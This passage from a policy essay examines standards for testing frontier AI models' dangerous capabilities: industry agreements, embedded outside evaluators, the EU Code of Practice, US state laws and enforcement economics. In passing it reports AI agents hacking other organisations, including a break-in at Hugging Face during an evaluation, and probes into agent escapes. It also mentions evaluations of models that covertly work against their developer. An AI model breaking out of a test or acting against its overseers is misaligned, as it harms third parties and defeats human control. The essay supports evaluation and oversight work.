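The Frontier Model Forum's guidance on testing describes its members' practices without setting a minimum. Its report on third-party assessments (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes how members carry them out "where appropriate", so a member that never thought them appropriate could skip them without departing from the report.

The members also disagree about what to measure a model against. In its report on risk thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, from marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to whatever exists when it comes out. The Forum worries that using marginal risk could lead to "risk creep", the gradual build-up of risk that Williams and colleagues compare to a boiling frog.

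The choice of baseline can change a test's result. Suppose novices using the tools of 2023 complete 20% of a laboratory plan on average, and a model crosses the threshold if it raises that by 20 percentage points. Four models then come out one after another.

| Model | Average with the model | Gain over 2023 tools | Gain over what was already available |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32% | 12 points | 12 points |
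| B | 46% | 26 points | 14 points |
| C | 61% | 41 points | 15 points |
| D | 77% | 57 points | 16 points |

B, C and D all exceed the threshold when measured against the fixed baseline, but no model ever does when measured against the moving one, even though novices now get almost four times as far as they did in 2023. This could happen even if all four developers tested with perfect rigour.

The Forum also sees a problem with the fixed baseline, which could handicap a developer whose competitors have weaker safeguards. Developers might be unable to keep it up without industry-wide or international standards. Here the industry's own body comes close to admitting that the stricter option depends on agreement. It still leaves the choice open, and suggests that developers might promise to be at least as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information for others to do the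 same. If everyone kept that promise, standards would not slip, but the promise would not raise them.

### Rivals, governments and independent testers

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models. VentureBeat reports that the reasoning models generally resisted jailbreaks well. Anthropic said tests like these work better when organisations share what they learn, because no single research team can explore all the useful ideas.

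Rivals have a big advantage as testers because they have no reason to go easy. If Anthropic could get stronger performance from an OpenAI model than OpenAI had, it would probably want to say so. But the exercise was mostly about how models behave in difficult simulated situations, and it set no minimum effort for finding dangerous abilities. Extending it to worst-case capability tests would mean giving a competitor a helpful-only version of the model and perhaps letting it fine-tune the model, which companies would be very reluctant to do.

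Governments can see confidential material and don't compete for customers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, but not China. The network finished its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, and AISI says that agreement among the institutes should make evaluations easier to compare. The guidance could improve the tests that third-party evaluators run, but a developer can avoid it by not hiring one.

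Evaluators have their own minimum standard, AEF-1, which several organisations have adopted. It is a set of "minimum operating conditions" with questions about the circumstances of a test and conflicts of interest. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR reports that before the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI agreed to give the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio five. SecureBio got four, so it reduced the scope of its assessment.

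AEF-1 didn't get SecureBio more time, but it led SecureBio to publish the shortfall, so readers know not to put much weight on a reassuring result. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

Independent testers have also used their own methods, which makes their results harder to compare. OpenAI describes this work as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own approach. Open-ended testing is good for finding surprises, and a standard shouldn't forbid it. But if one team spends a week on OpenAI's model and another spends a month on Google's with different tools, nobody can tell from the results which model is more capable.

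METR came closer to a common procedure with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning text, and to confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. It plans to repeat the exercise periodically, without waiting for new releases.

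This pilot is probably the best precedent for a common standard, because one team assessed four competitors from the inside without the companies having to reveal their secrets to one another. However, each company approved which of its confidential information METR could publish. The pilot was also a general assessment of risk, and METR did not turn its procedure into a minimum requirement for the companies' own capability tests.

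### The promises of autumn 2026

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. These pledges don't specify how hard a company should test or how it should treat an unclear result.

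Anthropic and OpenAI had already made a more ambitious promise, to let evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

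Reuters reported in October that, in negotiations over terms, both developers had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Anthropic then made some concessions to the evaluators, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the team has six people, with company hardware and office space. The team still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

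OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November. They agreed to much narrower jobs, according to the terms the companies published, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Developer | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people, employee-like access, no veto on publication |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report | Limited access, needs approval to publish |
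| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Access limited mainly to that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings public |

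The access OpenAI gives outside assessors clearly falls short of the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team can talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

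Under the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo can publish something it learned from talking to OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction would matter a lot in a check on capability testing, because an employee might mention problems that wouldn't show up in any published score, such as a test that ended two days early or a better set-up that somebody had no time to try. Apollo may at least say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the deal.

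By the beginning of December, METR was working inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had signed agreements for a first phase. If Apollo's four months began with the announcement, they end around mid-March 2027. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review that could finish around the new year, and Transluce and OpenAI also intend to hold a longer one in early 2027.

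None of these arrangements sets an elicitation standard. OpenAI's four assessments cover whether models misbehave and whether the company would notice, which is understandable after the break-in at Hugging Face. METR may run "elicitation experiments" on OpenAI's training run, but these are meant to bring out misbehaviour. SecureBio's review comes closest to checking worst-case capability claims, but SecureBio has the weakest publication rights of Anthropic's evaluators. Anthropic lists expertise, independence, access and freedom to publish as what an evaluator needs. A team could have all of these and still report on a company whose tests were too light, because there is no agreed minimum for testing.

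### Which costs a common standard would remove

Even if developers agreed on a standard as precise as the one in the first table, the strict developer would still have to pay for computing power, wait for results and publish alarming scores. The agreement would change each of these burdens differently.

A common standard would leave computing costs mostly unchanged. Each company would still have to pay for its own $600,000 programme of hacking exercises, even if its rivals ran the same one. Developers would save money on work that needs to be done only once. If the accord's six signatories each built a biology benchmark as expensive as the costlier one METR priced, at $2.9 million, they would spend $17.4 million in total. Sharing one would cost about $480,000 each. They could also share the $1.9 million laboratory trial for a little over $300,000 each. But a flaw in a shared test would mislead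 all six companies at once.

A common standard could remove much of the competitive disadvantage of delay. If every leading developer tests for six more weeks, none falls behind the others, and the lost business in the two-developer model disappears. Customers still get their models later, and developers earn the money later. A developer about to take the lead also takes it six weeks later, but no other member can use those weeks to overtake it.

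How much of the loss a common standard prevents depends on which companies join. Suppose a developer that waited alone would lose $100 million in business, $70 million of it to companies that have since joined the standard. If those companies wait too, the developer might lose only $30 million. It could lose more, because some customers who would have gone to a member may instead go to a company that hasn't joined.

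If all developers used the strict test and readers knew it, no company would look worse than its competitors merely for testing more strictly. But in the example of 100 models, every company would now report the strict test's 43 warnings, and the industry as a whole would look more dangerous than before. The developer with the most capable model would still get the worst headlines.

In the same example, each company that switched from the light test to a common standard would also get 20 more false alarms per 100 models. The switch may be good for the public, but the extra false alarms give these companies a strong reason to bargain over the rule for doubt, even if they are happy to run the same tests.

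### Would they agree on anything worth having?

A standard that needs everyone's consent tends towards what the least willing member will accept. Suppose five developers would make at most 20, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 attempts at a dangerous task. A standard that all five accept can require at most 20 attempts. If all 20 fail, the model's success rate could still be as high as about 14%. Requiring 300 attempts would lower that limit to 1% if they all failed, but would exclude the two developers willing to make only 20 and 100.

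A weak minimum standard can become a target. A company that makes 3,000 attempts may see little reason to continue when 20 earn the same certificate. Publishing the effort behind each score would help by making the difference visible. Developers could also agree that once any member shows that a method raises scores, all must use it within, say, three months. The minimum would then rise without a new negotiation each time. A member might keep a good method to itself to avoid the extra work, so outside evaluators would also need the power to trigger the rule.

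Competition law is a more serious obstacle to agreements that delay releases than to agreements on how to test. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would endanger the public. A pact among AI companies to delay their releases by six weeks looks similar, because it restricts when they compete. An agreement on how to measure a model's abilities is much closer to the technical standards that companies in many industries write together.

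Even technical standards can get companies into legal trouble. In 1988 the same court held that a maker of steel conduit, the piping around electrical wires, could be liable for packing a standards meeting with supporters to keep plastic conduit out of the electrical code. A testing standard so expensive that only the largest AI companies could meet it would raise the same suspicion that it was meant to exclude competitors. The risk is smaller if the process is open, clearly weaker models need only cheap tests, confidential results go to an evaluator instead of to rivals, and each company still chooses its own release date. Delays would then vary somewhat between companies, but most of the benefit would remain.

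The evaluators' independence is harder to secure. Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing power gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before choosing it as an assessor, and that Goodfire turned the offer down. None of this shows that any evaluator has softened a finding, but one that did would be very hard to catch.

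Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess, and OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. These rules are sensible, but the company still chooses its own evaluators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the research teams and sets different terms for each assessor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Developers could give up some of that power without waiting for a law. They could pay into a common fund and let a separate body assign evaluators to companies, so that an evaluator who reported bad results would still get work. All evaluators would have the same access terms, which no company could negotiate down.

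Some developers will not join a common standard, whatever its terms. All six signatories of the accord are American, and METR's pilot covered only four companies. A developer that doesn't join can release its model while the members are still testing. Under a marginal-risk baseline, that release could also make the members' next models look less risky by comparison. A fixed baseline prevents this effect on risk assessments, but the outside developer can still release first.

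Members of the agreement can limit what a developer outside it gains by withholding worst-case test results. If the developer's model has public weights, anyone can remove the model's refusals, run the full set of tests and publish the score next to the members' own. If the model is closed, members can only run less strict tests on the version on sale, publish that score and say that nobody outside the company knows how the model would score on the full set.

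## Requiring a testing standard by law

A law can cover every company that sells models in a market, while a voluntary agreement covers only the developers that join it. A regulator can also punish companies that test too little. How much this helps a strict developer depends on whether the law requires a set level of evidence or only makes companies publish something, and on how likely the regulator is to catch a company that tests lightly.

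### The economic case for a minimum

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained how good products can disappear from a market when buyers can't judge quality. His main example was used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad one. The same could happen with AI testing. Suppose customers would pay $10 a month for a strictly tested model and $4 for a lightly tested one, and the two cost $8 and $3 to supply. If half the models are of each kind and customers can't tell them apart, they will pay the average value, $7. The strict developers then lose $1 per subscription, so they leave the market or test less. Customers eventually notice and pay only $4.

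If the law required strict testing, customers could safely pay between $8 and $10. Each subscription would be worth $2 more than it cost to supply, compared with $1 for a lightly tested model. Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing*, showed that this kind of decline is a general problem and that minimum standards help in some cases, though they usually fall short of the ideal. For instance, a customer who valued a strictly tested model at only $7 would have nothing to buy.

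The blog Healthcare Economist, in a summary of Leland's paper, lists a low cost of providing quality among the conditions that favour a standard. Capability tests meet this condition fairly well at large developers, where a thorough programme might cost 1% as much as a big training run, although the delay can cost much more. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agrees with Leland that the problem is general but finds that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable, so customers' ignorance alone doesn't justify one.

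The argument is stronger for dangerous AI models because much of the harm would fall on people who never bought one. The buyer of a bad car suffers from its faults, but most victims of an engineered disease would not be customers of the company whose model helped to make it. This also weakens the case for certification, which tells buyers about quality and lets them choose. Leland thought certification would probably be better than licensing, according to Healthcare Economist, but a customer who knows that a developer hardly tested its model may buy it anyway because it is cheap.

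Leland also warned that an industry that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high, because a demanding standard keeps out cheaper competitors and lets existing companies charge more. This risk arises when the standard is compulsory and so binds competitors too. A voluntary testing standard tends to sink to what the least willing member will accept, since any company can refuse to join. The largest developers might support a law that required a $1.9 million laboratory trial for every model, however weak, because few small companies could afford it. Regulators need developers' technical advice, but they shouldn't let developers decide how strict the standard is.

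### What the EU's Code demands

The European Union has come closest to putting a standard of evidence into law. Its AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet these duties.

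| What a standard has to fix | What the Code requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Version and access | Testers get the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists | Whether the developer has to make one |
| Elicitation effort | State-of-the-art methods that at least match the relevant attackers | Who those attackers are and what they can spend |
| Attempts and budget | Enough computing power for long runs and repeats | Any figure |
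| Doubt | A safety margin that allows for under-elicitation | The size of the margin |
| Reporting | All relevant results, and how testers elicited them, go to the regulator | How much the public learns |

The Code's rule on effort calls for "state of the art" testing. Its glossary defines "best practice" as what developers generally accept as the best method, and "state of the art" as going beyond that. So a company can't defend a weak test by saying that its competitors all run the same one. If a strict developer shows that a new method raises scores, the others may have to use it too.

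Each developer writes the scenarios that determine which attackers are relevant, and this is a weakness. A company could assume a novice with a small budget, match that person's efforts and claim to have complied. The Code is much more specific about model theft, describing the outside attackers to guard against as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It could have described an attacker for capability tests in the same way.

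Outsiders can still check some of this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with the clause on elicitation. It checks for signs such as flexible token limits in hacking tests and results from five attempts instead of one.

When there is doubt, the Code puts the burden on the developer, which may go ahead only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. The required margin must allow for under-elicitation and improvements after the test. In the invented set of forty hacking exercises with a cut-off of twenty, a score of nineteen would be hard to defend as a pass because it leaves almost no margin. But the developer also writes the criteria for acceptable risk, so it could set the cut-off at thirty and treat nineteen as comfortably below it.

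### Time and outside evaluators

The Code says testers need enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the periods companies have allowed. METR got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 business days before its release, which was apparently the longest documented period for recent models at the time. SecureBio had only four days with GPT-6 Astra. Because the 20 days are only an example, a developer could argue that a narrow assessment needs less.

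Developers must also have qualified outside evaluators test a model, with the same access, time and resources as the company's own testers. These evaluators can't depend on the company financially or be under its control. A developer is exempt if the model is similar to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. It is also exempt if it searched early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable, but it must then count the missing outside test as extra uncertainty. This second exemption could matter a lot while there are so few good evaluators, and a company might be tempted to put little effort into the search.

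The first exception resembles the comparisons that developers already use to avoid testing weak models in full. If the new model scores no higher than the old one on light benchmarks, the developer can skip much of the work. The old model must normally have gone through a full assessment itself, which makes it harder for standards to slip a little with each model. But a model already on sale before July 2025 can also be used for the comparison, even if its developer tested it lightly.

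The European Commission expects developers to give outside researchers free access to a model after its release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. A company may not retaliate against researchers who follow its disclosure rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Those are better publication terms than some evaluators inside AI companies have now. Outside researchers could use this access to show that a company's tests had failed to bring out its model's full capabilities, but only once the model was on the market.

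Companies must send the regulator a report that includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. They must also compare the risks with safeguards in place against those of the fully elicited model, much as Bowen and colleagues recommend. The public may get only a summary, so the report helps a strict developer more with the regulator than with customers, who still can't tell whose tests were stricter.

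### Whether a developer has to follow it

The AI Act is binding, but developers don't have to sign the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can show they comply with the Act in other ways. The Code also states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so a regulator could still decide that a signatory's tests were too weak.

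Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter, the part relevant here, and Meta signed nothing. Meta must still obey the Act, but it may argue for a different way of testing, and the regulator would then have to show that this method was inadequate.

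The Act may not fully cover models before they go on sale. The Code calls for lighter tests during development and a full assessment at least before a model reaches the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, some lawyers think the Act doesn't apply to models still in testing. The site quotes a Commission official as clarifying that the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but that they would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. A developer that uses a powerful model only internally might therefore have no enforceable duty to test it strictly, even though its staff could rely on it for months.

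### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the office's powers over general-purpose models. The office can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order changes and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

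AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the office is adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. It can interview a company's staff during an investigation and has set up a confidential tool for whistleblowers. A year earlier, in a statement that appears with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of that chapter called for 100 people in the office's AI safety unit alone. They also wanted higher pay for technical experts, as in Britain's AISI.

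The first formal requests for information went out on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says that one set concerned safety, security and independent outside evaluations. If the answers are not good enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. This may be its most useful power for judging test quality, because an evaluation could show directly that a developer's tests had failed to bring out the model's full capabilities.

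The office then turned to the summer's accidents, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had hacked other organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the office was looking into both companies. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reported that their replies arrived on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies. It had not fined either company.

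These inquiries are about whether the companies foresaw and contained the risks of their tests. The first requests in August touched on the quality of evaluation, but there is no public decision yet on whether any developer tried hard enough to find a model's abilities. Regulators have also focused mainly on companies that ran realistic hacking tests and disclosed what went wrong, whereas a company that asked its model a few written questions would have had nothing to disclose.

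Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the regulator should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models rather than wait for a major incident. That seems right, because if the regulator investigated only after accidents, a developer could run weaker tests without scrutiny until one happened.

### California and New York

California and New York instead rely mainly on requiring companies to publish information and follow their own policies. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and build very large models. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outsiders took part in them. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and amended to resemble California's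 law more closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

These laws still let the company decide how hard to test. Suppose one developer promises in its framework to make 3,000 attempts at each dangerous task, and another promises "appropriate testing". If both make 300 attempts at each task, the first has broken its promise and the second probably hasn't. The first company's lawyers might well advise it to promise less next time.

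Legal enforcement also helps the strict developer, because a promise the state can enforce is more believable than one that depends on the company's goodwill. But California lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change, so the law wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from replacing its policy in February 2026. California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that ran a light test and claimed to have matched a determined attacker could violate that rule, though it could avoid this by claiming less.

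Requiring an audit would not change much if the auditor checked only whether the company had followed its own framework. The auditor could confirm that the company had run every test it promised even if all of the tests were weak. To judge the strength of the evidence, an auditor needs a standard that the company didn't write. The EU's requirement that testing match relevant attackers is a start.

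### The chance of being caught

Even a strict legal standard changes little if companies expect to get away with ignoring it. In the two-developer model from earlier, a company gains 1 by testing lightly, whatever its competitor does. Suppose the law imposes a penalty of 2 and the regulator catches a light tester with probability *q*. The expected penalty is 2*q*, so testing lightly stops paying only if

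2*q* > 1, or *q* > 1/2

In general, a legal standard deters light testing only if the chance of being caught exceeds the gain from testing lightly divided by the penalty. Each company then does better by testing strictly, even if it thinks the other will cheat. A market penalty that falls on a company only when it alone tests lightly doesn't have this effect.

A competitor that cares little about safety is harder to deter. The one that valued each safety benefit at only 0.5 gains 3.5 by testing lightly, so a penalty of 2 wouldn't deter it even if the regulator always caught it. With a penalty of 7, the regulator would again need a one-half chance of catching it.

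The table applies the same calculation to invented companies, using the maximum fines in the EU and California.

| Situation | Gain from testing lightly | Penalty | Chance of being caught has to exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, turnover of €40 billion, maximum fine | €100 million | €1.2 billion | 8% |
| Same company, a tenth of the maximum | €100 million | €120 million | 83% |
| EU, turnover of €200 million, maximum fine | €10 million | €15 million | 67% |
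| California, one violation, maximum fine | $100 million | $1 million | Even certainty isn't enough |

A California fine of $1 million could deter a company from skipping a $600,000 programme of hacking exercises if the chance of being caught were above 60% and skipping the programme saved no time. But the fine can't outweigh a valuable head start. Fines for several violations could add up, and bad publicity might cost more than the fine.

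To catch a company, the regulator has to examine it and then recognise that its test was weak. If the regulator examines 60% of models and recognises 70% of the weak tests it sees, the overall chance is 42%, too low for the example with a penalty of 2. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the strictest duties, so the EU's regulator could realistically examine all of them. Recognising a weak test is harder, since a report can describe sensible methods and leave out the one that would have raised the score. Whistleblowers and the power to run its own tests would probably help the regulator more with this than longer reports.

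The regulator may also punish strict testers by mistake. If it does so with probability *f*, testing strictly reduces a company's expected penalty by only 2(*q* − *f*). With *q* at 60% and *f* at 20%, the reduction is 0.8, less than the 1 a company gains by testing lightly. If strict testing leads to more accidents and accidents lead to investigations, *f* could even be higher than *q*, and the law would then discourage strict testing.

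### Making developers defend their assumptions

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a company relying on tests should have to publish the assumptions that must hold for the tests to be reassuring, along with its reasons for believing them, except for details that would help attackers. Outside experts would then review the assumptions and reasons. Development would have to stop if the experts found the reasons inadequate or if the tests showed too much danger.

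They list three assumptions for a model that already exists:

- The developer has thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks could not succeed at the real, dangerous ones.
- The testers have brought out enough of the model's ability.

Barnett and Thiergart add seven more for predictions about future models. For instance, weaker warning signs must appear before the dangerous ability does, and the gap between the two must be long enough for testers to notice the signs.

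A rule requiring developers to state the assumptions behind their tests would expose some weak tests that look fine in a report. A developer that limited each hacking attempt to 10 million tokens would have to state that attackers won't use more, or that more wouldn't help. A reviewer could reject that assumption by pointing to AISI's finding that recent models solved some tasks only with larger budgets. The rule wouldn't need to specify a token limit, which would soon go out of date.

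The approach also shows how quickly confidence in an argument falls as it depends on more assumptions. If each of the three assumptions independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 73%. For 95% confidence overall, each would need about a 98% chance. A prediction depends on seven assumptions, and at 90% each, the chance that all seven are true is 48%.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the three assumptions for misuse by people, but they don't see how anyone could currently justify them for a model that acts on its own. Taken literally, their rule might stop most advanced development at once. Some people would welcome that. But a regulator that didn't want to stop the whole industry would be under pressure to accept poor justifications, much as Karnofsky felt pressure inside Anthropic to find that its models were below the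 next threshold.

A milder version could require safeguards before a pause. If reviewers rejected an assumption about misuse, the developer would have to use the filters or vetted access it had already prepared, and would have to pause only if those were plainly not enough. The public would still learn from the declaration which parts of the argument the company couldn't defend. The EU's Code already includes part of this approach, since it calls for developers to explain the conditions under which their case for accepting the risk would no longer hold.

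### A compulsory waiting period

Another proposal would legally require every covered developer to wait a fixed period, say 20 business days, between finishing a model and using it for anything except tests. The wait would apply to use by the company's own staff as well as by its customers.

The rule has to cover internal use because a model can do harm before its public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that staff could misuse a model, somebody could steal it, or it might act against its developer. A wait that applied only to public release would also let a company use its best model to build the next one while everyone else waited. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post, warns against delaying public release unless the company also delays development and internal use.

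If all leading developers have to wait, the delay no longer puts one behind another. Suppose company A finishes a model on 1 March and company B finishes one on 15 March. If both must wait four weeks, A still starts using its model two weeks before B. Neither can gain time by testing less, so both might as well use the wait to test properly.

In the two-developer model, strict testing lowers a developer's payoff by 2. Suppose delay accounts for 1.6 of this, and computing power and staff for 0.4. Once everyone has to wait anyway, choosing the strict test lowers the payoff by only another 0.4. If the delay also caused the lost business, that loss disappears. Even the developer that values safety at 0.5 would then choose strict testing, although it had turned down a deal in which both developers were strict.

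Dates are also easier to check than the quality of a test. Computer records show when staff started using a model, and an employee who sees colleagues using it too early knows that the company is breaking the law.

It is hard to define when a model is finished. Developers train continuously and use intermediate versions, so a company could do most of its work with a snapshot taken a week before the official end of training. The law might apply the wait to any version that scores well above the last one cleared, but this would bring back arguments about scores. A company could also wait the full 20 days and learn very little because it ran only one weak test. The law would therefore still need a standard for the tests, even though the waiting period removes a reason to test lightly.

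It would also slow useful work. Four weeks of progress is about 1.1 points on Epoch AI's index, and the loss would grow with each generation if companies needed the new model to build its successor. Defenders who want a model to find flaws in their software would have to wait too. The delay may be worthwhile for a serious new danger, but it would be a waste for a model clearly weaker than last year's.

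A waiting period also doesn't make the tests safe. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation that a waiting period would have allowed.

### Rules for an immature science

Testing methods change quickly, and a detailed law could make companies keep using outdated ones. If lawmakers in early 2025 had fixed the budget for hacking tests at 10 million tokens, the rule would have been out of date by the end of that year. Anthropic's early rules about using 1% of compute for elicitation didn't last long either.

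The EU avoids this by requiring state-of-the-art testing and leaving the details to the Code. The experts who led the drafting wanted reviews at regular intervals, such as every two years, with guidance from the AI Office in between. Two years is a long time in this field, so most updates would have to come through the guidance. A regulator could publish current figures for token budgets and numbers of attempts every few months, so that companies would know what to do. It could let a company depart from those figures if the company showed that its own method found at least as much capability.

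Flexible wording is harder to enforce, though. A company can argue for years about what "state of the art" means, and the regulator is less likely to win. Companies that test lightly are then less likely to be punished, and the earlier calculation showed that the low chance of punishment is already a problem.

### Smaller firms, foreign firms and open weights

A $600,000 testing programme would add 1% to the cost of a $60 million training run, but 12% to the cost of a $5 million one. Leland's warning applies here. The EU presumes that a model is in its strictest category if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the drafting experts warned that hundreds of models could soon pass that limit. Many of them would be far behind the best. Raising the limit as the field advances, or using short benchmarks to screen out weak models, would protect smaller companies without exempting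 any dangerous model.

The Code also lets small companies write less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help. METR (2025) has drafted a model safety framework based on the Code, including its rules on elicitation and safety margins, which could save a small company some legal work. A small company whose model is near a capability threshold should still test it as thoroughly as a large company would, because a terrorist could do as much harm with it as with an equally capable model from a large company.

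Foreign developers are a harder problem. The EU can regulate any company that sells a model in its market, wherever the company is based, and AP notes that it can cut offenders off from that market. A company that earns a lot in Europe will probably test its model once to the EU's standard and sell the same model everywhere, but one that earns nothing there can ignore the law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the safety chapter may influence what people expect of developers worldwide, though developers can disregard those expectations.

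Political pressure may also limit the penalties. Soares reports that after the EU fined Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would face consequences. If this pressure makes officials reluctant to impose large fines on AI companies, the table's row for a tenth of the maximum fine is more realistic than its first row.

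A regulator can order a company to withdraw a model from its servers, but it can't retrieve copies that people have downloaded, so strict testing of an open-weight model has to come before release. If the developer is outside the law's reach, the regulator can test the published model and warn people about it, but it can't prevent the release.

Even with these gaps, the law can help a strict developer. The more of its competitors the law covers, the less business the developer loses by testing strictly. But the law does little to stop an attacker willing to use a dangerous model from abroad.

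### A legal minimum below the developer's own standard

Lawmakers will probably set the minimum lower than the strictest developer would like, so that developer still has to decide whether to do more than the law requires. Suppose, in the two-developer model, that the law brings everyone halfway to strict testing. If the remaining half has half the safety benefit, half the cost and half the effect on business, the developer compares a safety benefit of 1.5 with a cost of 1 plus lost business of 1. A developer that stays strict on principle still loses overall, but by 0.5 instead of 1.

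A law can reduce the business a company loses by testing more strictly than its competitors without reducing the benefit of better tests by the same amount. If it makes every company delay release for testing, it removes most of the lost business and leaves much of the benefit, so testing beyond the legal requirement becomes worthwhile. A law that requires every company to publish a vague framework removes almost none of the lost business.

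A low minimum could also hurt the developer's reputation if every model is described as compliant. Customers might reasonably assume the regulator had found the models equally well tested. Regulators could prevent this by publishing how much effort went into each result.

The strict developer can try to raise the minimum standard by showing the regulator which of its methods found abilities that the required tests missed. Under the EU's definition, a method at the forefront of research can become part of the state of the art that the developer's competitors have to match. But the regulator should check that the extra tests find more danger, because a large company also benefits from tests that its smaller rivals can't afford.
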